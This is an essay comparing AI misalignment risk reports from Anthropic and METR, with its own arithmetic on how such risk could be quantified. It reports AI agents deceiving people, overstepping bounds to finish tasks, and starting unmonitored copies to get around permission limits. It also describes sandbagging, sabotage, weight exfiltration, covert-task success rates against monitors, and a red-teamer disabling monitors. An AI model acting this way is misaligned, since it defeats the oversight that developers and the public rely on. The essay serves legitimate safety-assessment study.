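In its April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic assesses separately whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security. It applies both judgments to six pathways to harm. The model could quietly underperform on safety research, sabotage selected parts of it, plant weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, or poison those models' training data. It could also copy its weights to an outside computer, or run an unmonitored copy of itself inside Anthropic.

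For each pathway, Anthropic lists reasons for reassurance and rates their strength. None of the 21 ratings is above "moderate", and 10 are "weak". The reasons for reassurance about an unmonitored internal copy are among the weakest, with three rated weak and one moderate. Anthropic found it at least somewhat plausible that the model would start such a copy just to get around a permission or a usage limit, but had no evidence that the model would then use it for anything worse.

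Anthropic concluded from these ratings that the risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". The update doesn't give a rule for combining the ratings, and a reader can't work one out. Three moderate reasons would reduce a risk by a factor of 27 if each cut it threefold, or by a factor of 1,000 if each cut it tenfold.

According to the update, Mythos Preview was dishonest about working around obstacles, or tried to make this harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions. This upper bound, 1 in 500,000, equals model B's rate of misaligned actions. At that rate, a billion completions would contain 2,000 cases. Anthropic doesn't give the number of completions alongside the rate. Instead, it says that staff used the model heavily and as an autonomous agent, and that the model had the opportunity to perform most of the actions in the six pathways.

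Exposure does affect which risk pathways Anthropic includes. The April update left out harm through outside customers because few of them had access. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June, it added two pathways, in which the model undermines research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. The overall rating stayed the same. The June system card also shows how easily verbal ratings become inconsistent. Anthropic called the risk "low" in the executive summary and "very low" in the detailed assessment. Two months later, it deliberately dropped "very" to mark an increase in its estimate of catastrophic risk.

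That increase came in the August risk report, which defines risk as the total expected harm from misalignment that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic splits this total into kinds of misalignment. For each kind, it multiplies the probability that the misalignment exists by the harm it would do and the share of that harm that would not be prevented. This is close to the formula for expected harm, and because it gives a total, the result should rise as deployment grows. But Anthropic describes the terms with phrases such as "low" and "somewhat likely", which can't be multiplied. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the formula as an accounting identity but says he doesn't know how to calculate the total or use it.

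The September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 comes closest to a safety case that is updated during use. In it, Anthropic reviews the August claims and identifies those the new model weakens. One claim is that models are bad at misbehaving covertly. In a test of this, Mythos 5.1 completed a hidden task undetected by the monitor in 22% of attempts without written reasoning and 13.9% with it. Mythos Preview had succeeded in 15% of attempts in both conditions, against the weaker monitor used at the time. Anthropic concluded that better monitoring had roughly kept pace with the models' growing ability to act covertly. It thought its arguments probably supported an overall risk rating below "low", but kept the rating at "low" because of the cybersecurity incidents.

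METR's *Frontier Risk Report* assessed companies instead of models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It organized the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

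METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives mixed findings under each heading. Agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check, but they were much worse at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their bounds to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, though, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. Monitoring caught many cases of misbehavior but varied in quality. METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment in February and March 2026, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

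METR thinks periodic reviews of whole companies are much more promising for assessing misalignment risk than reviews of one model at its public release. A company can raise its total risk without releasing anything, by doubling its agents' work, widening their permissions or switching off a monitor. A review tied to releases would miss all three changes.

| Report | What it covers | A number it gives | Overall result |
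|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | One model, mostly inside Anthropic | Dishonesty about workarounds in under 0.0002% of completions | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| METR, February to March 2026 | Agents inside four companies | Software projects of days or weeks | Small rogue deployments plausible, highly robust ones not |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | A new model, as a revision of the August report | Hidden tasks succeeded in 13.9% to 22% of attempts | "Low" |
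| Sample report | Model B in one company | Exposure, rate, incidents and losses, with bounds | 50 incidents a year against a limit of 10 |

The published reports cover far worse outcomes than the sample does, and nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to estimate a frequency from. That is a good reason to state the final judgment in words rather than as a number, but it doesn't explain leaving out exposure, which a company can count.

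### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, including the risk of losing control of a model. They may express the estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, and it doesn't have to be numerical. The Code's examples include single words such as "moderate" or "critical", so a rating of "low" is an acceptable format.

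The Code requires developers to explain more of their reasoning. A developer has to tell the EU's AI Office why it considers the risk acceptable, what safety margin remains, and what foreseeable conditions would make the justification stop holding. It also has to update the report when it has grounds to think the justification no longer holds. An expiry line like model B's would be a good way to meet this requirement. Anthropic says it has a separate compliance framework for the Code and for California's law on frontier AI, so its public risk reports may not contain everything it tells regulators.

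### Whether the numbers are falsely precise

A director may remember "50 incidents" and "5%" from model B's report and forget the assumptions behind them. Errors in the estimates also multiply. If the rate, the share not stopped and the average loss could each be too high or too low by a factor of 3, the expected loss could be off by a factor of 27 in the worst case. If the three errors are independent, a factor of about 7 is more typical, which would put the range around an estimate of $500,000 at roughly $70,000 to $3.5 million.

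Words like "low" carry at least as much uncertainty as a numerical estimate and make it harder to see. Two people can agree that a risk is "low" without realizing that one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in 100,000. If a number with a range turns out to be wrong, its authors learn something. Writing down the estimate also shows which factor matters most. For model B, the share of incidents that cost millions is almost entirely a judgment call, so the company should spend its next month improving that estimate instead of refining the misaligned-action rate.

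The range matters more than the central estimate. A company that would publish the estimate of 50 without the upper end of 105 is probably better off publishing neither. For catastrophes, the range may span so many factors of ten that it hardly helps with the decision, and then the exposure table is the most useful part of the report.

### Whether a safety case only confirms what its authors believe

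In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The plane had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. They treated the case as a paperwork exercise and left about 40% of the hazards open. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that any safety case carries this risk, because people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is.

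AI developers face the same temptation, and could rely on a good alignment score as others relied on the Nimrod's 30 years of flying. Mowshowitz similarly criticizes Anthropic's argument that it would probably notice serious misbehavior, since Anthropic found the break-ins from its cybersecurity tests only when it searched its records after events at OpenAI. He also objects to using a fixed list of pathways. The developer designed its safeguards with eight known dangers in mind, so showing that those are under control is little evidence that a ninth would be.

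A safety case may also rely on safeguards that are not running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report also disclosed that filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon were missing from contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. An argument that multiplies by the filters' measured success rate would have been wrong for all of those chats.

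The usual remedy is to have someone look for flaws in the case. Anthropic had an internal team and METR review its 2025 report, and METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 with access to the unredacted text. Reviewers would add most by looking for a pathway that the case leaves out, then checking whether the existing safeguards would catch it. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe.

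Claims that share an assumption can also fail together. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its August claims would fail if models were good at misbehaving covertly. So those claims aren't independent of each other, just as a thousand copies of one model aren't.

### When usage is a trade secret

Competitors can learn from an exposure table how much a product does and for whom, so companies have reasons to keep it private. METR let each participant in its pilot withdraw silently at any point before approving the release of private information, and let participants redact or anonymize what they liked. It marked redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central, and that its need for good working relationships affected its decisions. Importantly,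 though, the companies had no right to approve the final report.

Even a published count is hard to use if the developer withholds details about exposure. After Anthropic disclosed three cybersecurity incidents, US Rep. Casar's office wrote to ask what period, models and kinds of evaluation the company's count of 141,006 runs covered. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether three incidents is a high rate or whether the rate is rising.

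A company can show whether risk has grown without publishing action or incident totals. It could report that model B will take 100 times as many high-access actions as model A did and cause 50 times as many effective incidents. An outside reviewer could check these ratios against the logs. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is a good precedent. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, got answers to more than two dozen questions, and tried to point out where its conclusions depended on private evidence.

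Ratios don't show whether the starting level was tolerable, though, so someone with the authority to object still has to see the totals. The EU's Code allows for this by requiring the full report to go to the AI Office and at most a summary to be published.

### Whether deception has a frequency

All of model B's report depends on the assumption that misaligned actions occur at a rate that a trial can estimate. This is reasonable for recklessness, which appears whenever an agent meets an obstacle, but a model deliberately deceiving its developers might behave perfectly until it had a good chance of success. UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage of safety research in its tests, but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of succeeding, which those tests might not catch.

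Such a model has no stable per-action rate. Its rate would be zero while it had little access and many people watching, and could jump when either changed. Wider exposure would then give the model more chances to cause harm and also change what it did with them, so the clean record that the company relied on when it widened access would not be evidence of how the model would behave afterward.

A safety case can assume that the model will try to cause harm, instead of estimating how often it would. In *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, Korbak, Clymer and colleagues (2025) have a red team (people who play the attacker) build a model that tries to steal data, then measure how often the safeguards stop it. This gives a testable probability, as long as the red team is at least as capable as the real model would be. In a similar exercise, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic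 playing a misaligned model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, as they read a model's reasoning.

Model B's report could list deception separately. Suppose the company estimates a 1% chance that model B is deceiving it, a 20% chance that a deceptive model would get past the safeguards, and a $50 million loss if it did. The expected loss is $100,000. The 1% is a degree of belief about a single fact, so the risk doesn't average out over more actions. Every copy has the same weights, so given the opportunity, either nearly all of them would deceive the company or none would.

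An alignment assessment should help to revise the 1%, but how much it helps is disputed. In April, Anthropic reasoned that if its assessment had missed dangerous tendencies in Mythos Preview, either the model had hidden them or the tests had never brought them out. It thought hiding was unlikely because the model wasn't good enough at keeping secrets or reasoning covertly. It thought a gap in the tests was less likely than not because it had watched the model doing real work inside the company. It concluded with moderate confidence that the model had no such tendencies.

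Redwood Research disputes the inference from "we found nothing" to "there was nothing to find", which holds only if the assessment would probably have caught a coherently misaligned model. By Bayes' rule, if the assessment would catch 90% of deceptive models and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the company's estimated probability that the model is deceptive from 1% to 0.1%, and the expected loss from deception from $100,000 to $10,000. If it would catch only 30%, the probability falls to 0.7% and the expected loss to $70,000. Nobody can measure the catch rate directly, because nobody has a collection of naturally deceptive models to test.

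Redwood Research doesn't conclude that Anthropic should have withheld the model. It considers today's assessments non-critical, because models at the level of Mythos Preview seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever an assessment finds. On that view, most of the reassurance comes from the models' limited capabilities, and it will shrink as they improve, even if every assessment finds no problems.
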